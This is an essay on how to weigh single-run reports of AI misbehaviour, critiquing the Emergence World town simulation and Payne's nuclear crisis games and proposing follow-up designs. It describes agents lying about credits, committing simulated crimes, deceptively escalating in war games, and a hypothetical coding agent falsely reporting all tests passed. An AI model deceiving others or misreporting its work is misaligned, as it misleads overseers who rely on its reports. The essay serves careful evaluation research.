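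Selective reporting also invalidates the 5% lower limit, which assumes that the tester would have reported the run whatever happened. If the true rate is 1% and the tester can choose from 30 runs, there is a 26% chance that at least one will show the behaviour and wrongly suggest a rate of at least 5%. If the true rate is just under 5%, the chance is 79%. The correct lower limit for 30 runs is 0.17%, from the table above. The limit is the same if the tester kept going until the behaviour appeared, and it first appeared on the 30th run. Choosing which behaviour to report after reading the log also invalidates the 5% limit, even if there was only one run.

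Summerfield and colleagues, who compare AI anecdotes with those from ape-language research, warn that researchers may select red-teaming results for their impact. On social media, selection is unavoidable, since few people post a conversation where nothing unusual happened. Shaffer Shane and colleagues say their transcripts can't show how often models scheme, because nobody knows how many conversations took place in total. They found 4.9 times as many incidents in the last month as in the first, while the number of posts discussing scheming grew only 1.7-fold. But they note that wider use of agents or changes in what people report could account for some of the increase.

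Selection doesn't weaken an existence claim in the same way. A verified deletion happened whether its transcript was picked from ten or ten million. But a larger search turns up more fakes and misreadings, so verification has to be more careful.

### Acting before the rate is known

People often defend publicising single cases by arguing that a rare but severe event can justify action before anyone knows its rate. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, argue that demanding too much evidence leads regulators to neglect some risks. Calls for evidence-based policy helped industries delay regulation of tobacco around 1965 and fossil fuels around 1985. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators calls the attack "a major warning shot" and adds that it might be the last.

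Decision theory supports part of this defence. Kaur compares the cost of deploying an unsafe model with the cost of an unnecessary delay. If the first is *L* times the second, delay is the better choice whenever the probability that the model is unsafe exceeds 1 / (1 + *L*). In the earlier example, suppose that a 20% rate would make the model unsafe and a 1% rate would be tolerable:

| Cost of a missed danger, relative to a needless delay | Delay if the probability exceeds | Before any run (10%) | One run, one sighting (69%) | One sighting published from 30 runs (30%) | All 30 runs published, one sighting (0.5%) |
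|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50% | Deploy | Delay | Deploy | Deploy |
| 4 times | 20% | Deploy | Delay | Delay | Deploy |
| 100 times | 1% | Delay | Delay | Delay | Deploy |

When a missed danger is four times as bad as a delay, one sighting is enough to change the decision, even if the tester selected it from 30 runs. When it is 100 times as bad, the stakes and the prior probability already justified delay before the first run, though the sighting may persuade people to act. In every row, publishing the other 29 runs would favour deployment, so even a strong case for precaution doesn't excuse leaving them out.

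The case for relying on a single run is strongest when even a low failure rate would be unacceptable. If companies run an agent a million times a day, a failure that occurs once in 10,000 runs will happen about 100 times a day. If each failure could destroy a hospital's records, the developer should act on the first verified case without waiting to learn whether the rate is 1% or 20%.

The response should also depend on how burdensome it is and how easily it can be reversed. One verified case may justify cutting off an agent's internet access for a week, but a permanent ban would need more evidence. Casper and colleagues propose that regulation first make it easier to identify and study AI risks, so that early action produces the missing evidence. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR says that a full investigation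 could take weeks or months, but that a narrower one could establish the basic facts sooner.

All of this depends on the reported event having actually happened. Suppose a severe failure occurs in one run out of 1,000, and the model reports every real failure but also falsely reports one in 2% of the other runs. In 1,000 runs, the model will make about one true report and 20 false ones, so any single report has only about a 5% chance of being true. The rarer the failure, the lower that chance becomes.

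A 5% chance of a catastrophe may be too high to ignore. The sensible first response is to check the log, since that is usually far less disruptive than withdrawing a model. If an attack may be under way and there is no time to check, it can make sense to disconnect the agent first and read the log afterwards.

Readers may be unable to check a self-generated score. For example, a model may rate its own behaviour 8 out of 10 for deceptiveness when the log contains no particular lie to confirm. Kaur calculates that a reproduced failure multiplies the odds that a model is capable of the behaviour by 1/*ε*, where *ε* is the probability of a false positive. This is an upper limit because it assumes that the test always succeeds on a capable model. A check with a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000 could multiply the odds by up to 1,000, but a self-rating that would look alarming half the time even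 for an incapable model could at most double them. For most self-generated scores, nobody has measured *ε*.

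## How do two widely reported simulations fare under these tests?

Two simulations of AI agents drew wide press coverage in 2026. Emergence World comes close to a single-run evaluation because the company behind it, Emergence AI, published only one run of each simulated town. The other, a set of nuclear crisis games, had 21 runs, but they covered so many pairings and scenarios that several of the main claims depend on three or four games.

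### Five towns, one published run each

Akkil and colleagues set up five copies of a town with more than 40 locations and put ten agents in each copy for 15 days. A different model ran all ten agents in each of four towns, and the fifth town mixed the four models. Every town had the same roles, rules and starting credits, and more than 120 tools for actions such as talking, voting, paying, punching and setting fire to buildings. The agents constantly lost energy, needed credits to recharge, and died if they ran out.

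The company's announcement, also by Akkil and colleagues, gives the crime counts. The last column below shows these counts divided by the approximate number of days each town lasted.

| Town | Agents alive at the end | Crimes | Crimes per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 | 46 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0, after about 4 days | 183 | 46 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0, within 7 days | 2 | 0.3 |
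| Mixed | 3 | 352 | 23 |

The press read this as a safety ranking. Angelo (2026) declared in the headline of a Fortune article, *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society*, that "Claude was the safest". The article notes that Gemini's agents committed the most crimes, but Grok's committed them just as fast and died sooner. It doesn't mention that the figures come from one run of each town.

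The paper makes more modest claims. Akkil and colleagues ran each configuration "several times" and write that the numbers varied while the overall behaviour of each town stayed consistent. They published one "representative" run per town and say in their limitations section that they make no statistical claims about model rankings. But this caution is missing from their definition of the crime indicator, which treats a high count under identical rules as a sign that the tendency comes from the model and not the environment.

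The unpublished runs could settle the main comparison. Even a difference of 0 versus 683 crimes can't be statistically significant with one run of each town, but four runs of each would be enough if every Gemini run had more crime than every Claude run. The two populations probably differ under these prompts, given the size of the gap and the report of consistent repeats. But the paper doesn't give the number of repeats, their crime counts or the rule for choosing the representative run, so readers can't check that consistency.

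It is also unclear what counted as consistent. Akkil and colleagues themselves gave each town one of five labels, and two towns got labels that don't fit the definitions. A town has collapsed if fewer than half of its agents are still operating before the 15 days are up. The GPT-5-mini town lost all ten agents but was labelled "dysfunction without governance", which requires an intact population. The mixed town lost seven and got a label meant for towns that fit no other category. If labels are applied this loosely, quite different runs could be counted as the same outcome.

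The ranking also covers only particular versions of the models, which a headline about "Claude" and "Grok" can obscure. The team chose cheaper versions over each company's best, and the Grok agents used one with step-by-step reasoning switched off.

The prompts were identical, but they were also not neutral. Agents had to maintain their "influence", and the prompt listed punching and intimidating others among the ways to do so, while also describing physical violence as criminal. The "conflict mediator" was told to manufacture conflict, including through "physical confrontations", and the intelligence specialist was told to "take what you can". The crime count therefore partly measures how each model resolves contradictory instructions. A model that plays its role more literally will commit more crimes, which may or may not predict what it would do in an ordinary job.

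### Which indicators are records of events?

The paper scores each town on eleven indicators, most of which don't depend on a model's opinion.

| Kind of data | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Logged events | Survival, crimes, votes, places visited, tools used, public posts, credit holdings and transfers, new constitutional articles, new tools |
| Labels declared by the agents | Relationships |
| Classifications by a judge | "Soft violations" such as lying and bribery |

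The study's main strength is its nine logged indicators, which other people can recount because the company released the logs. Language models still influence three of them. One model reviews blog posts before publication, another carries out the proposals that pass, including constitutional amendments, and a third checks the code of new tools.

An accurate log can also give a misleading indicator. Akkil and colleagues interpret the 98% of votes in favour in the Claude town as a sign of rubber-stamping, but the figure may partly reflect the voting rule. A proposal passed automatically once six agents besides its proposer had voted for it. Agents cast 332 votes on 58 proposals, an average of 5.7 per proposal. If voting closed when a proposal passed, up to three of the ten agents had no chance to object to it.

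The relationship scores are weaker evidence because they come from labels that the agents gave one another. Gemini's town had the highest Bonds score, with 43 of the 90 possible links, compared with about 32 in Claude's. Bonds counts any declared relationship, including "rival", so a town of rivals can score as high as a town of friends, although the paper suggests that a score as high as Gemini's indicates a well-connected society.

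### The audit of deception flags

For soft violations, Gemini 2.5 Flash read all 70,489 logged actions and flagged possible deception. Akkil and colleagues then checked every flag against the credit ledger, the voting records and the action log.

| Town | Flagged | Confirmed | Set aside | Wrong | Impossible to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 29 | 18 | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| Mixed | 28 | 12 | 0 | 7 | 9 |
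| Gemini | 16 | 5 | 0 | 3 | 8 |
| Grok | 8 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 81 | 39 | 11 | 14 | 17 |

The audit confirmed fewer than half of the judge's deception flags. Some of the others marked truthful reports of theft or arson that the judge had mistaken for fabrications. Without the audit, the Claude and mixed towns would have looked equally deceptive.

In most of the confirmed cases, an agent begged for credits by claiming to have none when the ledger showed it had some. The prompt displayed each agent's balance at the start of every turn, so the agents generally had the correct figure when they made the claim. This is good evidence that they can deceive one another for gain. It is less clear that they broke a rule. The paper lists deception among the prohibited acts, but the town's starting constitution, which the paper prints in full, has no article against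 lying.

The Claude town had no crimes but the most confirmed deception, which complicates the claim that it was the safest. However, the deception ranking is no more reliable than the crime ranking. An agent that told the same lie to five others produced five flags, and all 29 of the Claude town's flags came from about six episodes, so they are not 29 independent lies. The towns also lasted for different lengths of time, and the Claude town had 1.2 confirmed deceptions per day compared with about 1.0 in the Grok town.

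The audit also checked only flagged actions, so it couldn't find lies the judge had missed. The judge belongs to the same model family as the agents in the Gemini town, and Akkil and colleagues acknowledge that this may have led it to miss more lies there. Checking the flags can't correct such a bias, which would resemble self-preference. The Claude town's total is also uncertain because 11 flags were set aside. These came from agents spreading false claims as part of declared experiments on the other residents, and counting them would raise the total from 18 to 29.

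The records were just as useful for checking other soft violations. In the Grok town alone, agents made about 25 offers to trade something for a vote. Across all five towns, the records confirmed only two such deals and no completed bribes.

### Do agents pick up bad habits from their neighbours?

In the announcement, Akkil and colleagues say that Claude-based agents were peaceful on their own but adopted intimidation and theft in the mixed town. They conclude that safety depends on the whole population as well as on the model.

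The log supports a smaller claim, that a Claude agent can retaliate under these conditions. The mixed town had two Claude agents, and one of them, Kade, committed all three of their recorded violations. On the tenth day, Kade threatened a Gemini agent called Flora once and robbed it twice, after Flora had burned down Kade's home twice.

Comparing the two towns doesn't show that the neighbours changed Kade's behaviour. Kade committed three violations in 4,122 actions in the mixed town, but took only 1,826 actions in the Claude town. At the mixed town's rate, Kade would have averaged 1.3 violations in the Claude town and committed none about 26% of the time. This calculation treats the three violations as independent, but they came from one quarrel, so the evidence that the neighbours had an effect is even weaker.

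Grok's agents changed more, with violations falling from 4.6% of their actions in their own town to 0.4% in the mixed one. Akkil and colleagues attribute the drop to the more peaceful agents around Grok's. But the mixed town had only three Grok agents, in three of the ten roles. Roles or individual histories may matter a lot, since the rates for the mixed town's three Gemini agents ranged from 0.6% to 7.8%.

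Even the total for the mixed town is uncertain. The announcement gives 352 crimes, the paper's breakdown by agent adds up to 237 violations, and the judge's raw output has 600. The judge counted attempts and mere mentions, which explains its higher figure. Neither the paper nor the announcement explains the difference between 352 and 237, although both figures are supposed to come from the log.

### Twenty-one nuclear crises

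In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each turn, a model assessed itself and its opponent, forecast the opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options that ranged from complete surrender to strategic nuclear war. Each option had a hidden value between −95 and 1,000, and the side that chose the higher-valued option generally gained territory.

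Each pair of models played six games, and each model played itself once. Nine games had no deadline except a 40-turn limit, and 12 had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns. This design is much better than one run per model, and Payne released the code and results. But with seven scenarios and six games per pair, each pair averaged about one game per scenario.

### What the win record supports

Claude won 8 of its 12 games against the other models, GPT-5.2 won 6 and Gemini won 4. Payne calls this "a clear performance hierarchy". The exact 95% interval for Claude's win rate is about 35% to 90%, and Gemini's is 10% to 65%. If every game were a coin toss, at least one model would win 8 or more games in about 56% of such tournaments, so we should expect a record like this even if there were no hierarchy.

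Claude beat GPT-5.2 in all three games without a deadline and lost all three games with one. With only three games per condition, even this complete reversal has a two-sided p-value of 0.1. Across all opponents, GPT-5.2 won none of its 4 games without a deadline and 6 of its 8 games with one, which gives p = 0.06.

The evidence that GPT-5.2 behaved differently under a deadline is stronger than the evidence that its results differed. Against other models, it reached the level of tactical nuclear use in one of four games without a deadline and in all eight games with a deadline (p = 0.018). But Payne mentions no preregistration, and this is one of many comparisons in the paper.

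Even if the difference is real, the deadline may not be the cause, because no scenario appeared both with and without one. The games without deadlines were about alliances and shifts in power. Those with deadlines included an imminent nuclear attack and a plot to overthrow the government, either of which might have made a model more aggressive even without time pressure. Payne acknowledges in a footnote that the effects can't be fully separated.

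Some figures also don't fit a 21-game tournament. One passage describes 12 comeback victories as 35% of games, which would mean about 34 games, but a table gives 8 out of 21. The passage may be left over from an earlier draft or a larger set of games. If there were other games, readers would need to know why they were left out.

### The accident rule

To imitate the confusion of a real crisis, Payne added random accidents. Whenever a model chose an action at or above the level of nuclear signalling, there was a 5% to 15% chance that the game would replace it with one that was one to three steps more severe, never milder. Accidents happened 46 times, in 18 of the 21 games.

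Three games included a full strategic nuclear war. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that accidents produced two of them. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final nuclear warning in one game and an expanded campaign of tactical strikes in the other, and the accident rule turned both into attacks on population centres. Only Gemini chose full nuclear war, and it did so once.

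The paper discloses this several times, but elsewhere it treats the accidents as choices. It says that GPT-5.2 "proved willing" to reach the highest level, and it includes both accidents in GPT-5.2's rate of strategic war. The Tom's Hardware headline, *AI chatbots used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of AI war games*, also counts all three wars as strikes that the models launched.

Payne appears not to have replied to the post directly. But Payne (2026) had already written in *Shall we play a game?*, a feature published the same day as the paper, that full strategic war happened "a couple of times by accident, just once as a deliberate choice". The critic and Payne therefore agree on the facts but disagree about how the paper and the press used them.

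The post also argues that Claude may have been lucky. Payne writes that Claude never started a full nuclear war and calls this a learned ceiling. Claude reached the level of a strategic nuclear threat ten times, and from there an accident of two or three steps leads to full war. If all three sizes of accident are equally likely, there was a 29% to 65% chance that at least one of those ten threats would have become a full war. Claude's choices are better evidence of restraint than the outcomes, but they don't distinguish it from the other models either. Each model appeared 14 times, counting both sides of the games in which a model played itself. Gemini chose full war in one appearance, and Claude and GPT-5.2 chose it in none.

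The rule also undermines one of the paper's main examples of deception. Payne describes GPT-5.2 building a reputation for restraint over 18 turns and then exploiting it with a devastating strike. The paper lists an announced level of 725 and an action of 1,000 for the final turn. But GPT-5.2 had chosen the 725 it had announced, and the accident raised the action to 1,000. The paper has better evidence of deception elsewhere, such as Claude's private explanation that a sudden escalation would exploit its opponent's expectation of restraint.

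### Did the models know their own abilities?

At the start of each turn, the models assessed how well they could forecast, judge an opponent's honesty and reason about their own thinking. Payne says these self-assessments can be compared with performance and, in the abstract, credits the models with "credible metacognitive self-awareness". But the paper doesn't include the comparison. It reports forecasting errors and quotes the models' descriptions of themselves in separate places.

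| Model | Average forecasting error | Typical direction | How the model described itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85 points | Almost none | Its intellectual approach "may create overconfidence" |
| GPT-5.2 | 97 points | Expected too little aggression | Its grasp of uncertainty had not improved its predictions |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 149 points | Expected too much aggression | Its decisions rested on "a calculating assessment of my own biases" |

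The quotations match the forecast errors only loosely. Those from GPT-5.2 express doubt about its forecasts, but it was nearly as accurate as Claude, while those from Gemini sound assured and its errors were the largest. Other quotations might give the opposite impression, since the models produced about 780,000 words and Payne describes no independent coding of them.

The errors aren't a fair measure of skill either, because the steps on the scale are uneven. All 11 conventional options above the status quo are between 3 and 100 points, while a single step near the top can be 150 points. A model that plays long games with little escalation will therefore tend to have smaller errors. GPT-5.2 played two games that lasted all 40 turns, including one against itself in which neither side went beyond nuclear signalling.

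To show self-knowledge, a model would have to rate itself higher on the turns when its forecasts were better. The study collected the data needed to check this, but until someone runs that check, the claim of self-knowledge rests on selected quotations.

One self-assessment also affected the games. The chance of an accident was 5% if a model rated the risk of miscalculation as low and 15% if it rated the risk as high. The accident counts therefore partly reflect the models' own risk ratings.

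### What the 95% counts

The most widely reported figure was that 95% of games involved tactical nuclear use. That is 20 of 21 games, with an exact 95% confidence interval of 76% to nearly 100%. Unlike the win rates, this figure is precise enough to show that most games in this simulation, with these models, reached tactical nuclear use.

Press reports described the 95% figure in different ways. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) applied it to signalling in general, but at least one side signalled in every game, and both sides did in 95%. Common Dreams wrote that the models decided to deploy nuclear weapons in 95% of the scenarios. Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) presented the figure as a preference for using nuclear weapons.

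A high share of games can reach the tactical level even if models rarely choose actions at that level. The games averaged about 31 actions, counting both sides. If each action independently had a 9% chance of reaching the tactical level, about 95% of games (1 − 0.91³¹) would reach it at least once. According to *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, even the most aggressive model chose such actions at most 11% of the time.

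Some of those actions were not nuclear strikes. The paper counts any action valued at 450 or more as tactical use, including two higher options that are only threats. Payne notes three occasions when a model made such a threat before either side had used a weapon. Accidents may also have pushed some actions up to 450, because another nuclear threat is just one step below it.

Axios reported that opponents de-escalated 25% of the time after an enemy used nuclear weapons, and the same claim appears in Payne's feature. In the paper, however, the 25% covers all nuclear-level actions, including mere signalling. For tactical use, the paper gives 18% in one place and 14% in another.

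The models never chose any of the eight options for making concessions or surrendering. But the scenarios discouraged such choices. One included a warning that the country would lose its allies if it backed down, and another included a statement that success required "decisive nuclear action". The finding is accurate for these games but is little evidence of what the models would do if concessions could bring benefits.

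*Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) describes a border crisis game in which AI players carried out nuclear demonstrations but avoided war over several turns. League and Dawson had expected more escalation because of earlier studies, including Payne's, so they raised the stakes. One game can't overturn a rate from 21 games, but it shows that AI models don't always escalate to war in a simulated nuclear crisis.

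The cause of the escalation is also unknown. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, suggest that models learn from a literature on nuclear strategy that covers threats much more than backing down. Payne suggests that training on human ratings made GPT-5.2 more restrained, but acknowledges that no outsider can prove it. The games tested neither explanation. Panda and Reddie also argue that such games provide data about language models, not about how human leaders would act in a crisis.

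### Sorting the claims

| Simulation | Claim | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergence World | Agents will steal, attack others and burn buildings despite being told that these are crimes | Established | The log records completed actions, though the prompts partly encouraged them |
| Emergence World | Agents will lie about their credits to get more | Established | The ledger contradicts what they said |
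| Emergence World | Claude agents commit fewer crimes than Gemini or Grok agents | Lead | The gap is very large, but there is one published run of each town |
| Emergence World | Claude agents deceive more than the others | Unsupported | The flags come from about six episodes, and nobody knows how many lies the judge missed |
| Emergence World | Agents adopt the norms of those around them | Lead | The Claude evidence is one quarrel, and the Grok comparison involves different roles |
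| Emergence World | The first week reveals how a town will end | Lead | The researchers noticed the pattern afterwards, in five runs |
| Nuclear games | These models usually escalate to the tactical nuclear level in this game | Established | It happened in 20 of 21 games, though the count includes some threats and possibly accidents |
| Nuclear games | A model can choose full nuclear war | Established | Gemini did so once |
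| Nuclear games | GPT-5.2 was willing to start a full nuclear war | Unsupported | Accidents produced both cases |
| Nuclear games | Deadlines make GPT-5.2 more aggressive | Lead | Its behaviour changed sharply, but the scenarios changed too |
| Nuclear games | Claude is the strongest player | Unsupported | Equally good models would often produce such a record |
| Nuclear games | The models can judge their own abilities | Unsupported | The paper doesn't compare their self-assessments with their performance |
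| Nuclear games | Training on human ratings explains GPT-5.2's restraint | Unsupported | No game varied the training |

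## How should such a result be used and followed up?

Readers can sort the claims in any report of this kind as the table above does, by working through five questions.

### A procedure for readers

1. What did the researchers repeat? Look for the unit that started afresh each time, such as a task, a game or a whole town. The number of those units is the sample size, however many actions each one contains.
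2. Who or what produced the score? It may be a program, a person, another model or the evaluated model itself.
3. Does the record agree with the score? In one set of trials described in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, a model submitted work every time, but an external check accepted only 44% of it.
4. How many runs, prompts and metrics did the researchers leave out? If they don't say, assume that they picked the published run from several.
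5. What is the strongest claim that the answers support? Restate it in the past tense with the number of runs and the source of the score, and drop any cause that the researchers didn't vary.

A score from an interested party can be accurate if there is an answer key, so the second question isn't about motives. Epoch AI compared published scores for eight models on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, with its own runs and found no significant differences. Seven of the published scores came from the models' developers. Six of those seven were higher than Epoch AI's, but by at most 2.8 points, and Epoch AI's scores had standard errors of 2 to 3.2 points.

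The three claims below are invented. Each reads like an estimate, and the last column restates it as a lead.

| Claim | What the researchers did | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|
| "Model A breaks 23.7% of its agreements." | Ran one simulated market, in which the same few agents made 38 agreements | In one simulated market, agents running on Model A broke 9 of 38 agreements, according to the ledger. |
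| "Model B is the most honest of the four, scoring 9.2 out of 10." | Ran four models once each and asked each to rate its own honesty | Model B gave itself the highest honesty rating of four models after one run each. Nobody compared the ratings with the logs. |
| "Agents left alone for a week start fixing prices." | Ran 12 simulations, read the logs and published the most striking one | In one of 12 runs, three agents agreed by message to charge the same price. The researchers had not been looking for this. |

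Each restated claim needs a different check. Checking the first requires runs in more markets, because all 38 agreements come from one. For the second, someone could compare Model B's statements with the existing logs before paying for any new runs. Checking the third requires a registered definition of price-fixing and new runs.

### What authors should report

Readers can answer these questions only if authors publish the details. At a minimum, authors should give:

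- the number of runs in each condition, including pilots, crashes and discarded runs, with the reason for discarding each one
- how they chose any run that they describe in detail
- every prompt and the complete logs, including the results of tool calls
- who or what assigned each score, with the version and prompt of any judge
- every metric they calculated, including those that showed nothing
- the exact model version and the dates of the runs

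Many studies leave out some of this. In *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence*, Iacono (2026) examined 40 studies of AI models and found that only seven identified the model version precisely. Iacono picked the studies for variety, so the proportion may differ elsewhere. Iacono also cites a review of 55 papers, which found that 61% lacked intermediate traces, the records of what happened between the prompt and the final output.

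Authors should also avoid reporting results more precisely than the design supports. Even 96 runs may give a rate only to within 10 percentage points, so a decimal place adds no information. If each model had one run, they can list the models alphabetically, because a table sorted by score will look like a ranking regardless of the caption.

With more runs, authors can show how well the ranking holds up under reasonable changes to the analysis. After auditing its own results, *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) recommends publishing this information beside any ranking. Only one of the seven claims and assumptions it audited remained strongly supported. The audit found every failure without collecting new data, so authors could run such checks before they publish.

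### Which leads to check first

A rich simulation can produce dozens of leads, more than most teams can test. *Means to valuable exploration II* (Höfler, McDonald and colleagues, 2023) advises researchers to put forward only their few most promising claims, which saves resources for follow-up tests.

The choice of which lead to check first should depend on how much harm the behaviour would do if the lead were true, how plausible the lead is, and how much work it would take to check. A lead that has a 5% chance of revealing a serious failure and takes an hour to check should come before one that points to a likely but harmless quirk and would take a month. Researchers can compare the leads from the two simulations in this way.

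| Lead | Why it would matter | Plausibility | Cheapest useful check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude agents commit fewer crimes than Gemini agents | It could affect which model people trust to work unsupervised | High, given 0 crimes against 683 | Publish the crime counts from the runs that already exist |
| Deadlines make GPT-5.2 more aggressive | Crises usually involve time pressure | Moderate, because the scenarios changed too | Play the same scenarios with and without a deadline |
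| The first week reveals how a town will end | It would mainly save computing costs | Low, because the researchers noticed it afterwards in five runs | Write down a prediction after seven days of each new run |

The crime comparison comes first because Emergence AI could settle much of it by releasing numbers it already has. The deadline test would need new games, but it would distinguish between two explanations that the original games could not tell apart.

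User complaints can also suggest what to test. People often say that a model gets worse in the weeks after its release, perhaps because the company has cut its running costs. The blogger NinjaHawk (2026) tested this in *We measured Opus 5.5 for 30 days. Here's what we found* by asking Claude Opus 5.5 the same 78 questions every day, along with 12 control questions. NinjaHawk had screened 2,336 questions for ones that the model got right only some of the time, because about 97% always had the same result and could not reveal a small change.

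Accuracy was 58.4% in the first ten days, 59.2% in the next ten and 57.1% in the ten after that. Neither change met the threshold that NinjaHawk registered in advance. With a standard error of 1.8 points, the test would probably have detected a 5-point drop but not a drop of 1 or 2 points, so the result is evidence against a large decline on these questions but doesn't rule out a small one.

### How drug regulators treat a single case

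Drug regulators have a formal process for moving from a case report to a conclusion. The European Medicines Agency calls the starting point a signal. Its *Questions & answers on signal management* (2026) defines this as information that suggests a new link, possibly a causal one, between a treatment and an event, and that is "judged to be of sufficient likelihood to justify verificatory action".

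Whoever detects a signal begins by deciding whether the documents justify further analysis. A regulator then has 30 days to decide whether the EU's drug safety committee should take up the signal. EMA's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX* (2017) states that confirming a signal does not establish that the drug caused the event. If the committee wants more data, the company usually has two months to supply them and the committee has 60 days to assess them. The committee may then ask for a new safety study, recommend a warning or decide that routine monitoring is enough.

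The guideline's criteria for judging a signal apply well to AI. Assessors remove duplicate reports, and a reader should likewise count one lie told to five agents as one case, even if it was flagged five times. Assessors also compare the number of cases with the number of patients who took the drug, and the AI equivalent of the number of patients is the number of runs. Finally, they check whether the event ended when patients stopped taking the drug and returned when they resumed it.

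That last comparison is often impossible with patients, because giving someone a suspect drug again could harm them. A tester can remove a suspected cause from an AI agent's instructions, put it back and repeat the comparison a hundred times. But a company may change or withdraw the model within months, while a drug's active substance stays the same as regulators investigate it.

### A follow-up from start to finish

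Suppose someone publishes a run in which an agent had to write a program that passed 40 tests. Three of the tests contradicted others, so no program could pass them all. The agent reported that all 40 had passed, although the log showed 37, and rated its report's accuracy 9 out of 10. Its instructions said that a client expected a clean result that day, and the person who published the run suspects that this sentence caused the false report.

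The tester first defines a misreport as a final message in which the agent claims more passes than the tests show. Messages that give no result go into a separate category, and the tester repeats and discloses any crashed run. Because the contradictory tests remain, every run gives the agent an opportunity to misreport.

The tester then adds a control condition, which has the same instructions without the sentence about the client. The tester keeps everything else the same and runs trials of the two conditions in random order, so that if the company changes the model halfway through, the change affects both conditions about equally.

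The tester runs a protected copy of the tests on the finished program, and a script compares the number of passes with the number the agent reported in its message. The agent's rating of its own accuracy is not used in the result. Before the first run, the tester tries the script on 20 messages written by hand, half of them false, to check whether it catches the false ones. If some messages need a person to interpret them, two people label them separately and report their agreement as kappa.

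The tester then registers the definition, the prompts, the number of runs and the analysis. The original run doesn't count towards the total, because it suggested the hypothesis.

The number of runs depends on the question. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one misreport if the true rate is 5%, the tester needs

*n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.05) = 58.4

or 59 runs. To estimate the rate to within 10 percentage points at 95% confidence, the tester needs

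*n* = 1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.1² ≈ 96

The second formula uses a rate of 50%, where the uncertainty is greatest, so 96 runs give a narrower interval for any other rate. Both formulas assume that the runs are independent, so the tester resets the agent's files and memory between runs.

If 59 runs with the original instructions produce no misreport, the rate in this setup is probably below 5%. A behaviour that occurs in 1% of runs would not appear in a set of 59 about 55% of the time, and 299 runs would be needed for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

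With 96 runs, the possible results include these, using Wilson intervals:

| Misreports in 96 runs | Observed rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% to 4% |
| 5 | 5% | 2% to 12% |
| 24 | 25% | 17% to 35% |
| 48 | 50% | 40% to 60% |

The tester needs 96 runs of each condition, or 192 in total, to compare the two. If the agent misreports in 24 runs with the sentence about the client and 5 without it, the sentence raised the misreporting rate by about 20 percentage points, with a 95% interval of roughly 10 to 30. The tester has then turned the lead into an estimate of how much the sentence, which they varied, affects misreporting.

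Detecting smaller effects takes many more runs. By the usual power calculation, 96 runs per condition give an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 5% to about 18%, but a rise from 5% to 10% would take more than 400. The result also applies only to this program and these tests. A tester who wants to know about programming in general should spread the runs over many programs and treat each program as a group in the analysis.

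### When a run costs too much to repeat

This plan is impractical for some tasks. GPT-6.1 Sol takes 4 to 10 hours for one attempt at the lamp-building task, so 192 runs would take 768 to 1,920 hours.

The tester can often isolate the part of the run that matters. To study false reports, they could give the agent a finished program and its test log and ask only for the final message, which takes minutes. But the agent's behaviour may depend on what came before, so one that has spent hours promising to fix the program may report differently from one that has just received it. A few full runs can show whether the short version produces roughly the same behaviour, though they can't establish that the rates are equal.

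Researchers can also save the state of a long run and restart it from that point. In the mixed town of Emergence World, the agent Kade robbed Flora after Flora had burned down Kade's home twice. The researchers could restart the town just before the second fire, let the fire happen in half of the restarts and block it in the other half. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* calls a similar technique "replay from a changed step". The restarts would show whether the second fire made a robbery more likely, given everything that had already happened in that town.

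They would not show how often such a quarrel develops, because every restart has the same past. Suppose *B* is the variance caused by different histories and *W* is the variance among restarts of the same history. With *K* separate histories and *r* restarts of each,

variance of the average = *B* / *K* + *W* / (*K* × *r*)

If the variance between histories (*B*) and the variance between restarts of the same history (*W*) are both 1, a single run has a variance of 2. Averaging thirty restarts of one history reduces it only to 1.03, while averaging six restarts of each of five histories reduces it to 0.23. Both designs use thirty restarts, so it is worth the extra effort to produce several different histories.

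Testers can also compare fewer conditions. With a budget of 12 runs, they could test four models three times each, but a permutation test comparing any two of those models could not give a two-sided p-value below 0.10. Testing two models six times each lowers that limit to about 0.002. The second design covers fewer models but gives testers a much better chance of detecting a difference between them.

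### How long does a finding last?

Careful follow-up takes time, and the finding may no longer hold by the time it is finished. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, retested 50 widely cited findings about language models on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. For each finding, they used the same setup on every model and fitted a trend to estimate how much of the original effect remained by the end of September 2026. They classified a finding as expired if no more than a fifth of the original effect remained.

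| Result | Findings | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Expired | 22 (44%) | Miscounting letters, inventing citations, giving up a correct answer when challenged |
| Weakened | 17 (34%) | Judges' preference for longer answers, vulnerability to jailbreaks |
| Persisted | 8 (16%) | Mostly preferences and judgments |
| Strengthened | 3 (6%) | Judges' self-preference, praise that follows the user's preferences, uneven choice of random numbers |

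Most of the findings disappeared or became much weaker within 15 months of publication. In 2023, for example, 55% of the citations in ChatGPT's short literature reviews were fake. When Queen and Zou sent the same prompts to GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, the models rarely invented a citation.

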